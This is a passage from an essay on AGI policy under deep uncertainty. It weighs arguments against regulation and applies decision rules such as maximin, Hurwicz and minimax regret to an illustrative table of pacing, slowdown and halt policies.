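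Alexander's own rule for total ignorance has a similar flaw. He would give a 50 percent probability to any statement he knew nothing about. If someone applied that rule to "AGI kills everyone", "AGI makes everyone rich" and "AGI changes very little", the probabilities would add up to 150 percent, although at most one can be true. Alexander did not use this rule for AI, but put the chance of extinction at 33 percent after thinking about the question at length.

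Ignorance alone therefore supports neither side. Let p₀ be the probability of a catastrophe under no new policy, p₁ its probability under some other policy, L the loss a catastrophe would cause and C the cost of the policy. The policy is worth adopting if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

Someone with no idea what p₀ and p₁ are can't tell whether the left side is huge, zero or negative. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust all estimates of AI risk, also argue that the effects of every policy, including inaction, are uncertain even in direction.

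Cowen's reasons for going ahead are themselves forecasts about AI's benefits, America's position, China's conduct and the prospects for diplomacy. Anyone who dismisses detailed predictions of disaster because the future is unforeseeable should be equally wary of these forecasts. Some dangers are also easier to predict than the long-run future. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* observed that engineers can tell when a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will eventually do to civilization.

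Cowen is right that refusing to build AI would not preserve the world of the 1990s. He writes that "if we do nothing" the upheaval will come anyway and may bring no reward. By doing nothing he means holding AI back, which is the opposite of adding no policy. His point counts against a halt meant to keep things as they are, but it has little bearing on whether to spend an extra year on safety. Cowen has also funded some alignment work.

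The ignorance argument is stronger with an added rule about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If so, uncertainty about AGI is a reason against bans and perhaps against licenses, but not against spending public money on defenses. The rule is harder to apply when the freedom may endanger other people, since reasonable people can also reject the developers' belief that the danger is acceptable.

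### Someone will build it anyway

Amodei himself made a strong case for futility in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Completed with a premise about costs, it goes:

1. The recipe for powerful AI is simple, and many organizations can follow it.
2. If one company stops, others will carry on, and if all the democracies stop, authoritarian states will carry on, because AI is so valuable and nobody can enforce a ban.
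3. No policy can therefore stop AI or slow it substantially.
4. A policy that can do neither has costs but no benefits.

Conclusion: governments should add no policy.

By September Amodei was urging the industry to slow down, though in November he still called a pause infeasible. He seems to have largely dropped the claim that nobody can slow AI, while still holding that nobody can stop it. Past attempts to restrain technologies suggest that he is right to treat the two claims differently.

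In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than half a century later, only nine countries have them. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this partly to enriched uranium, which is hard to make or bypass. They also say that enforcing limits on the spread of these weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons program for years after signing it.

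Restraint has worked worst on information. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, sought guaranteed access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of these measures, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Civilian nuclear power, by contrast, slowed without a worldwide attempt to stop it. Accidents hurt the countries where they happened, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that the backlash severely limited what the technology achieved.

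AI resembles both uranium and encryption in some ways. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, emphasizes the resemblance to uranium in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), noting that frontier AI needs large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like uranium, because the techniques are widely known and rivals can match a new model within months. Chips may limit who reaches the frontier first without preventing others from catching up soon afterward.

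Carlsmith concedes that better algorithms would gradually undo a limit on chips. Suppose governments halt frontier training, but computing power equal to a fraction f of what the leading company uses stays hidden from them. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, the hidden chips can match the old frontier after

t = log(1/f) ÷ log(g) years.

If f, the hidden share of the leader's computing power, is 1 percent and algorithms improve threefold a year, this takes about 4.2 years. If they improve tenfold a year, it takes two. The formula assumes that the hidden stock does not grow and that its owners have the best algorithms. With these invented numbers, the halt would not last, but it would still provide the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. If f were 10 percent and algorithms improved tenfold a year, the halt would provide only one year.

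The claim that a policy must slow AI to be useful is also false. Incident reports and better defenses for hospitals help people respond to accidents however fast AI develops. If AGI is inevitable, preparing for it becomes more valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restrictions can gain only a few months, governments should urgently strengthen their defenses before dangerous capabilities spread.

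### Intervention would backfire

Someone can accept that a government is able to slow AI and still think it should not try. In its strongest form, this argument combines fears that different people have raised:

1. Any policy strong enough to restrain AI would concentrate power, hand the lead to authoritarian rivals or end progress for good.
2. These harms would outweigh the ones it prevented.
3. Weaker policies would grow into strong ones.

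Conclusion: governments should add no policy.

Carlsmith takes most of these dangers seriously, although he favors restraint. He worries most that an international agreement might concentrate power and centralize AI development. An agreement that only required a halt would be relatively simple. But if it also let safety research continue and approved new models once they were safe enough, somebody would have to evaluate the models. Carlsmith doubts that an international body could easily do that unless member countries shared algorithms and other secrets. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that if a few companies supply all the models, a flaw in one exposes everybody who depends on it, much as computer worms once spread through the many machines running Windows.

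Power can also concentrate without a new policy, and the AI Futures Project expects this to happen in the present race. Governments already have broad powers. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk without a new law on AGI, which Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a troubling example of state control. A well-written statute could limit such powers. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht fears that intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees will end up controlling frontier AI. He recommends dividing authority between civilian and intelligence agencies, between Congress and the executive, and between government and outside bodies. Most of this would require new rules.

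The fear of losing to rivals is a stronger argument against long delays than against short ones. Amodei estimates that China is seldom more than a year behind. Even if the 90-day wait he proposes set American companies back by the full 90 days, they would lose about a quarter of a one-year lead. Four successive models delayed this much would erase that lead if China did not slow down. Lifland and colleagues argue, however, that China would slow down to the extent that its companies copy American ones. An analysis by RAND, a research institute, also divides the competition into five races, including adopting AI across the economy and managing its risks. A country that came second in building AGI could still lead in those two.

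In the November 30 post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) defends the claim that a pause would end progress. On this view, steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment drive AI. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, so a pause would probably scare investors away and bring an "AI winter", a long period of little money or progress. Only the slower improvement of chips would then drive AI forward. Wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

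Katja Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that a society which stopped AI would very probably start again before long, because people don't forget about something so useful. She compares the worry that it never would to that of someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again.

History gives each of them some support. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Within a year, participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules, and most of the work resumed. AI research also recovered from funding collapses in the 1970s and 1980s. Nuclear power fits wolajacy's view better, since it grew slowly for decades in many countries despite being useful. But even in the post's account, chips keep improving, which suggests a long delay rather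 than a permanent end.

A rough calculation shows how likely a permanent end would have to be to rule out a temporary halt. Count a future with safe AGI as 1 and extinction as 0. Suppose that going ahead carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, and that a temporary halt would cut it to 10 percent. Going ahead is worth 0.8. If the halt has a probability r of becoming permanent, and a future without AGI is worth v, the halt is worth

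r × v + (1 − r) × 0.9.

If v is 0.5, the halt is better whenever r is below 25 percent. Even if v is zero, meaning that living without AGI is no better than extinction, the halt is better whenever r is below about 11 percent. This calculation leaves out people who would die during the delay. If the halt cuts risk only to 18 percent, the two thresholds fall to about 6 and 2 percent, and wolajacy's fear becomes much harder to dismiss. That fear applies mainly to halts, because pacing lets development continue and so leaves less momentum to rebuild.

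Grace also thinks the harm from regulating too much is "minuscule" compared with the harm from regulating too little. She expects bad rules mostly to slow AI by accident, which she would welcome. But she dismisses the harm too quickly if Carlsmith is right about the dangers involving power and rivals, because a bad rule could create those dangers without making AI any safer.

Carlsmith lists two more ways a policy could fail. A clumsy policy could provoke a political backlash, and a pause could build up an "overhang", a stock of unused progress that reaches an unprepared society all at once. Amodei thinks a backlash has happened before. In his account, sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 made AI risk a partisan subject, and by 2025 and 2026 politicians were thinking more about AI's opportunities. *AI pause the case for ASAP*, a post in favor of an early pause, suggests that a successful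 pause could instead make people more willing to support a second, because they would have seen one work. It adds that nobody can stop AI at a moment's notice, so waiting for the perfect time to pause means going further into danger.

This argument depends on the claim that mild rules grow into harsh ones, since an incident-reporting law does not by itself centralize AI or frighten off investors. Kapoor and Narayanan reason that as models improve and copies spread, a government determined to keep dangerous capabilities from the public would have to control open models, then ordinary access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask advocates of strong intervention to say where they would stop. But in some of their own examples, the government retreated. It gave up most of its encryption controls, and a 1995 bill that would have banned bomb-making instructions online became much narrower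 before it passed. In another example, bombings with dynamite helped bring about lasting FBI surveillance. Because mild rules sometimes escalate, lawmakers have a reason to write limits and expiry dates into them.

Carlsmith's main reply to opponents of restraint is that if they admit humanity might survive only by slowing AI down, but refuse to prepare for that, then in the cases where slowing down is necessary, "our plan is to die". He recommends "building the brakes", which means making it possible to slow AI if stronger evidence of danger appears. A government could do this without using the brakes right away. Somebody would control the brakes, so the fear of concentrated power still applies, but the fears about rivals and an AI winter apply much less.

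### What the arguments support

The low-risk argument supports adding no policy only if existing law is enough, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Without that premise, it supports resilience and rules for particular industries. The backfire argument supports adding no policy only if nearly every mild rule would escalate or itself do serious harm. Otherwise, it is a reason to prefer short delays to long ones, spread authority among several bodies, and avoid a halt with no plan for restarting.

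If the futility argument is sound, it rules out a permanent worldwide halt but not slower development or better defenses. Ignorance alone does not support any policy over another, but it does make measures that produce information more attractive, such as the incident reports and outside evaluations that several bills in Congress would require.

Many lighter policies are compatible with most of what opponents of intervention believe. Tim Fist and Saif Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, accept that AI is making rapid progress toward automating its own research but are unsure how much this will speed up AI or endanger people. They still think the possible stakes justify some preparation now. To defend adding no policy, an opponent has to show that even such preparation would do more harm than good.

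## Deep uncertainty and what it does to a comparison

The case for a policy on AGI depends on how much the policy would change the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. Estimates of that chance range from almost zero to near certainty, and people disagree just as widely about how much any given law would change it.

### Risk, uncertainty and surprise

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. His example of risk was a champagne maker who doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows from past years roughly how many will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unlike one another to be grouped and counted, such as starting a new kind of business. The owner may have a hunch about the odds but has no record to check it against.

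*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines deep uncertainty as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the main forces at work produce results, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. This is broader than Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, which concerns only probabilities. People who agree on every probability can still face deep uncertainty because they value the outcomes differently.

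Disagreement becomes deep uncertainty when no test that both sides would accept can settle it before they must choose. Two engineers who disagree about whether a bridge can carry a 40-ton truck have an easier problem, because they can load the bridge with sandbags and find out.

Unawareness means failing to list an outcome at all. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking gave the example of *The Economist*'s preview of 2020, published in late 2019, which did not mention a pandemic. Epidemiologists had warned of one for years, so a group can be unaware of something others know well. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) writes that both experts and decision-makers are "sure to be surprised" by the changes now under way. He argues that advice built on predictions can then undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. He recommends using several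 models, learning along the way and looking for robust options, which do acceptably well across many plausible futures.

### Why AGI qualifies

Nobody has built AGI, so there are no past cases to count. The closest thing to a record is a set of old predictions about when it would arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites an analysis of 95 such predictions, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier failed predictions.

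Experts also disagree about how AI development works. Sarma and colleagues identify three main disputes: whether larger versions of today's systems would be enough for AGI, how fast AGI would spread through the economy, and how fast AI would improve once it could do AI research. People with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. The field may still lack shared standards for what counts as evidence, in which case more data alone will not settle the disputes.

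People also disagree about values. Bostrom's simplest model counts only the years that people now alive would gain or lose. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would accept a much longer delay for a small cut in the risk of extinction, even if they agreed with Bostrom on all the facts.

### How far apart the estimates are

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, is among the more pessimistic insiders. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay *TIME* published on October 3, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. This rough estimate reflects several basic disputes that Irving expects to stay open until it is too late to change course, and Irving calls for a pause now.

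Other estimates are much lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares a panel of AI experts with four leading AI models. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects the views of individuals. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered estimates from "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

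| Who | Outcome | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | "Doom", loosely defined | No date | 99.9% |
| Irving, October 2026 | AI kills everyone | No date | About 50% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 12.3% |
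| Panel of AI experts, mid-2026 | AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

The estimates differ partly because they are about different outcomes. Humanity could lose power without anybody dying, so the researchers' 5 percent and the panel's 5 percent are estimates of different things. Different definitions can also make people seem closer in their views than they are. Extinction would kill far more than 10 percent of people, so the panel should think it even less likely than the catastrophe they were judging. The gap between the panel and Irving is therefore probably wider than 5 versus 50 percent.

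Definitions and dates also change as people repeat the numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute describes Amodei as giving a 25 percent chance of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as giving a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could fall well short of extinction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such figures, which is true in Knight's sense. But her article also changes an Anthropic researcher's estimate for the next decade into one for 2030.

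Forecasters' track records do not clearly show whom to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Yet *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did equally well on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters were among those who most underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, while company leaders overestimated it only slightly. If faster progress is more dangerous, this is some reason to distrust the lowest estimates of danger. But company leaders could forecast speed well and still be wrong about safety.

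### What forecasts can and cannot settle

Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of when AGI will arrive but did not assess how dangerous it will be. They rate three signals as highly robust: the growth of computing power, the amount of investment, and the general shift of forecasts toward earlier dates. They have little confidence in specific dates or in estimates of economic effects.

Changing only the wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labor only by 2116. Experts also disagree widely on the same question. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30 percent. A proof of one of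 these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was found with Claude in 2026.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that planners should use forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for, rather than design a policy around a single predicted date. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. For AGI, the review recommends investing in technical expertise, model evaluation and monitoring, which would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. It also warns that early regulation has drawbacks that are hard to see. For example, compliance may favor large companies over startups, and nobody can measure how much research the rules prevented.

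Even an accurate forecast may not help much in choosing a policy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government can know an event has a 20 percent chance of happening and still know very little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Governments need conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if they adopt a given policy.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* provides a partial comparison. Its median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 5 percent if it progresses rapidly. The difference of 4 percentage points does not measure how much deliberately slowing AI would reduce the risk. Progress might be slow because the technology has reached a limit, and AI that cannot improve is less dangerous for that reason alone. A law that slowed only American companies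 would not have the same effect.

Better forecasters may not solve this soon. AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because if Congress adopts pacing, nobody will see what would have happened without it.

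### Belief as a range

Someone who cannot settle on one probability for an event may still be able to rule some out. Imprecise probability theory represents such a belief as a range, say 20 to 60 percent, or more generally as a set of probability functions. Each function assigns a probability to every state of the world, and all of them are compatible with the person's evidence. Under one common rule, an option ranks above another only if it has the higher expected value under every function in the set.

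Take the invented values from the earlier comparison of pacing with no new policy. If AI is easy to make safe, no new policy is worth 100 and pacing 80. If it is hard, no new policy is worth 0 and pacing 30. Let h be the probability that it is hard. Then

EV(no new policy) = (1 − h) × 100 + h × 0 = 100 − 100h

EV(pacing) = (1 − h) × 80 + h × 30 = 80 − 50h.

Pacing and adopting no new policy are equal when h is 40 percent. At 20 percent, adopting no new policy is ahead by 80 to 70, and at 60 percent, pacing is ahead by 50 to 40. For someone whose range for h is 20 to 60 percent, neither option ranks above the other.

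This lack of a ranking is different from a tie. If the options were exactly equal, any small improvement to pacing would put it ahead. Suppose a better design adds 1 point to pacing in both states. The break-even probability falls from 40 to 38 percent, which is still inside the range, so there is still no ranking. A slightly lower price would not produce one either.

Even under deep uncertainty about how dangerous AI is, a government can sometimes be sure that one policy beats another. Suppose adding incident reports to pacing is worth 2 points in both states. Pacing alone has an expected value between 50 and 70, and pacing with reports has an expected value between 52 and 72. The ranges overlap almost completely, but pacing with reports is better by 2 points whatever h is.

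The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasoned similarly about research in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He was too uncertain to argue for any estimate of the risk, but he thought that if mathematicians could reduce it by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. His calculation depends on the change in the risk, not its level. People who disagree about the level may readily agree that safety research lowers it, but they will find it harder to agree that a halt does.

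Some philosophers reject ranges and think a rational person always assigns a claim a single probability. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga imagined two bets on a claim. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, while the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But a person whose range for the claim is 10 to 80 percent could reject both bets, one after the other, since each has a negative expected value somewhere in the range. One reply is that a sensible person would consider the two bets together. The same advice applies to governments, which may reject several measures one at a time even though the whole package would clearly help.

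### Cluelessness and unlisted outcomes

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) used imprecise probabilities in *Cluelessness* to study the distant effects of actions. She began with easy cases. Helping an old lady across the road might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a murderous dictator, but it is exactly as plausible that refusing to help would. The two possibilities cancel out, so people can judge the act by its foreseeable effects.

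In what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect lasting effects, but they point in different directions and do not match. AGI policy is like this. Pacing would give safety researchers more time, but it might also help a rival take the lead. These effects work through different mechanisms and their sizes are unknown, so they may not cancel out. Lok Lam Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails, which would make the problem more widespread than Greaves believes.

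In *Simplifying cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) describes a clueless person as having no idea what to do. A wide spread of possible results is not enough to make someone clueless, because a gambler who knows the odds may face enormous gains and losses and still know which bet is better.

The obvious response is to make the best estimate possible and act on it. Greaves allows that this may be correct, though the philosopher Andreas Mogensen considers it naive. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, defends a version in which a clueless person has a best guess, but more thought or evidence could easily move it. In the pacing example, pacing comes out 2.5 points ahead if the best guess for h is 45 percent, and no new policy comes out ahead by the same amount if it is 35 percent. Lewis's approach therefore always gives an answer, but that answer may soon change.

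Unawareness adds a further difficulty, because even a set of probability functions covers only the outcomes on somebody's list. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson examine how people should reason when they suspect that their list is incomplete. One approach is to add a catch-all outcome, "something not listed here". Let u be its probability, which we can assume is the same for both options. Let g be pacing's lead over no new policy on the listed outcomes, and d its lead on the unlisted ones, which is negative if pacing does worse there. Pacing's overall lead is

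(1 − u) × g + u × d.

If g is 5 points and u is 10 percent, pacing stays ahead unless it does more than 45 points worse on the unlisted outcomes. If u is 50 percent, doing just over 5 points worse on them reverses the ranking. A small lead is therefore fairly safe when the list is nearly complete, but unreliable when half the possibilities are missing. Nobody can measure u, but Lempert and colleagues warn that over decades the most important factors may be hard to imagine today.

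Anthony DiGiovanni draws a more radical conclusion in his essay series *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025). He argues that people are unaware of so many possible consequences that trying to weigh them all impartially gives no guidance about what to do. His argument applies to inaction too, since it also has consequences nobody has thought of.

### Does cluelessness favor doing nothing?

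Not knowing what a policy would lead to in the long run is not enough reason for governments to leave AI alone, because nobody knows what leaving it alone would lead to either. Pacing can fail to rank above no new policy without ranking below it. Anyone arguing from cluelessness to inaction needs another premise that treats the two differently.

One candidate rule keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better under every admissible probability. The economist Truman Bewley made an assumption of this kind in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), mainly to explain how people behave. In the pacing example, the rule has the same flaw as loss aversion, because a government would keep whichever policy it already had.

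Another possible premise is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2021) shows that this can imply people should do as little as possible. Even driving to a shop changes who meets whom and which accidents happen, so over the centuries it causes vast harms as well as vast benefits, and the premise gives the harms more weight. The paper presents this conclusion as a problem for such moral views and does not recommend paralysis. Applied evenly, the premise would rule out action by AI companies as well as by regulators.

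Narayanan and Kapoor defend a rule, which applies only to governments, against restricting freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs. If a ban or strict licensing ranks neither above nor below having no new policy, the rule favors having no new policy. It does not apply to policies that restrict nobody.

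## Decision rules and the policies they choose

A government that cannot settle on probabilities still has to adopt some policy, even if that policy is to do nothing. Around 1950, mathematicians and economists proposed several decision rules for this situation. Each rule selects an option from a table of options, states and outcomes, without anyone having to know how likely the states are. The rules are simple enough to apply by hand, but each can select a different option from the same table.

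### A table of four policies

The table below compares four of the six options on AGI in three states of the world. The scores are illustrative and are not based on any forecast. A score of 100 means people soon enjoy the benefits of safe AGI, and 0 means a misaligned takeover or something equally bad.

| Policy | Making AI safe is easy | Hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 100 | 10 | 0 |
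| Pacing | 90 | 45 | 5 |
| Verified slowdown | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| Indefinite halt | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Adopting no new policy brings the benefits soonest, so it does best if safety is easy and very badly otherwise. Pacing gives up a little speed for a much better result in the hard state. The slowdown allows enough time to solve a hard problem but not a very hard one. It also delays the benefits. A halt that lasts scores the same in every state, because the difficulty of making AGI safe doesn't matter if nobody builds it.

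The scores also measure how much better one outcome is than another, so going from 10 to 30 is half as large an improvement as going from 30 to 70. A government acting alone can choose only between the first two rows, since a verified slowdown or a worldwide halt needs others to agree. Governments that can act together can choose from the full table.

### Four rules that need no probabilities

The oldest rule, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats all the states as equally likely if there is no reason to think one more likely than another. It then picks the option with the highest average. The averages are about 37 for no new policy, 47 for pacing, 50 for the slowdown and 30 for the halt, so the rule picks the slowdown.

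Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced, considers only each policy's worst outcome and chooses the policy whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcomes here are 0, 5, 10 and 30, so it chooses the halt. It would still choose the halt even if the slowdown scored 1,000 in the first two states.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz thought that the best case should count too. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces this rule to a three-page note that Hurwicz wrote in 1951. The chooser picks a weight a between 0 and 1 for the best case, and each option gets the score

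a × (best outcome) + (1 − a) × (worst outcome).

With equal weight on the best and worst outcomes, adopting no new policy scores highest at 50, followed by pacing at 47.5, the slowdown at 40 and the halt at 30. Adopting no new policy scores highest whenever a, the weight on the best outcome, is above one third. Pacing scores highest when a is between about 0.29 and one third, and the halt scores highest below that range. The slowdown never scores highest. People can find their own weight by asking what is the lowest guaranteed score they would accept in place of an option that yields either 0 or 100. Someone who would settle for 40 has a weight of 0.4.

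Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given state is how far it falls short of the best option in that state. If safety is hard, for example, the best option is the slowdown at 70, so pacing, at 45, has a regret of 70 − 45 = 25.

| Policy | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Regret if very hard | Largest regret |
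|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 0 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Pacing | 10 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Verified slowdown | 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Indefinite halt | 70 | 40 | 0 | 70 |

Pacing wins because it is never more than 25 points behind the best option, although it is not the best option in any of the three states. Each of the four rules has now led to a different policy, using the same table.

### Taking inaction off the list

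Suppose the governments agree that leaving things alone is unacceptable and delete the first row. The remaining options keep their order under the other three rules, but minimax regret now chooses the slowdown over pacing. The best score in the easy state drops from 100 to pacing's 90, so the slowdown's regret there falls from 30 to 20, now its largest regret in any state. Pacing's largest regret is still 25, because it comes from the other two states.

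The option of no new policy was far from winning under this rule, yet including it changed which of two other policies won. The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a serious fault, since an option nobody will choose should not affect the choice among the rest. It also gives power to whoever writes the list. An official who wanted pacing could help it win just by keeping inaction on the list.

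One possible fix is to compare the options two at a time. The slowdown then beats each of the other three, including pacing, so it wins whether or not inaction is on the list. But on other tables this method can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

A defender of minimax regret can reply that regret makes sense only relative to what people could have done. If governments could have left AI alone, and safety proved easy, they would have lost 30 points by slowing down, even if they had left inaction off their list of options. On this view, the list should contain every feasible option and nothing else, so inaction nearly always belongs on it.

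Feasibility also affects what the other rules pick. Amodei considers a pause infeasible. If the halt is excluded, maximin picks the slowdown, whose worst case is 10. If a single government can choose only between pacing and no new policy, then equal probabilities, maximin and minimax regret all pick pacing. The Hurwicz rule with equal weights still picks no new policy, by 50 to 47.5.

### How much probability the choice needs

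A chooser who knows even a little about the probabilities can do without these rules. Let p be the chance that making AI safe is easy, and suppose that the two harder states are equally likely. Then

EV(no new policy) = 5 + 95p

EV(pacing) = 25 + 65p

EV(verified slowdown) = 40 + 30p

EV(indefinite halt) = 30.

The slowdown has the highest expected value if p is below 3/7 (about 43 percent), pacing does if p is between 3/7 and 2/3, and no new policy does if p is above 2/3. The halt is never best on these assumptions. It could be best only if the probability of the very hard state alone were above two thirds, and it would certainly be best if that probability were above about 71 percent.

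People can therefore disagree a good deal about the odds and still support the same policy. Someone who gives the easy state a 10 percent chance and someone who gives it 40 percent should both prefer the slowdown. People need to settle such a disagreement only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

The thresholds depend on the scores, and someone who expects intervention to backfire would choose different ones. Suppose pacing scored only 90, 15 and 0, because the extra time did little good or a careless rival used it to catch up. If international agreement were also impossible, adopting no new policy would beat pacing whenever p was above 20 percent. Many disputes that seem to be about caution may be about how to score pacing.

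### Why no rule meets every condition

One way to choose among the rules is to write down conditions that any sensible rule should meet and see which rules meet them. The mathematician John Milnor (1951) tried this with the four rules above in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND memorandum that appeared in a book in 1954. All four meet some basic conditions. They put the options in a consistent order, ignore the names of the states, and prefer an option that is better in every state. They differ on three further conditions.

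| Condition | Equal probabilities | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option does not reorder the others | Meets | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Adding the same amount to every option in one state changes nothing | Meets | Fails | Fails | Meets |
| Splitting a state into two identical ones changes nothing | Fails | Meets | Meets | Meets |

Minimax regret fails the first condition, as deleting the no-new-policy option showed. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule with equal weights fail the second. If unrelated luck made every policy turn out 25 points better in the very hard state, the gain would come whatever the governments did, so it seems irrelevant to their choice. But the halt's worst case would stay at 30 while the slowdown's rose from 10 to 35, so maximin would switch from the halt to the slowdown. The Hurwicz rule would switch from no new policy to pacing.

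The equal-probabilities rule fails the third. Suppose an analyst divides the easy state in two, according to whether today's safety methods work or researchers find better ones in time. Each policy scores the same in both. Two of the four states are now easy, so the easy outcomes get half the total weight instead of a third. Pacing then wins with an average of 57.5 against 55 for the slowdown, even though nothing about AI has changed. Pacing would still win if the analyst divided the easy state into five.

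Milnor proved that no rule of this kind can meet all the conditions. The basic conditions and the first two in the table together require the chooser to use equal probabilities, but that rule fails the third condition.

Assigning equal probabilities gives an answer that depends on how an analyst happens to divide the states, but Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that this objection proves too much, because every plausible rival has problems too. An example based on the slowdown shows why. Option B is the slowdown in the table, which scores 70, 70 and 10. Option A is a botched version that scores 70, 10 and 10, because its inspectors achieve nothing if safety is hard. Option C scores 10, 70 and 70.

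1. A and C each have the same score in the hard state as in the very hard one, so the third condition allows the chooser to merge those two states. A then scores 70 or 10, and C scores 10 or 70. To someone who knows nothing about the states, A and C are equally good.
2. C and B have the same three scores in a different order, so they are equally good too.
3. A and B must therefore be equally good.

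But B is 60 points better than A if safety is hard, and never worse. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule lead to the absurd conclusion that the two are equal, because A and B have the same best and worst cases. Hurwicz proved in 1951 that only rules based on the best and worst cases satisfy conditions much like these. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* finds each condition plausible on its own but the result too restrictive.

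Maximin and the Hurwicz rule both leave out the hard state, which is a serious drawback for AGI. In the table, the policies differ greatly in that state, where extra time does the most good. Amodei's case for pacing is largely about the hard state.

The problem comes from assuming complete ignorance. If someone gives the easy state a 40 percent chance, its parts will still add up to 40 percent however they divide it. Gustafsson considers another solution, counting two states as different only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them, but expects that this would produce an enormous number of states.

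### The precautionary principle

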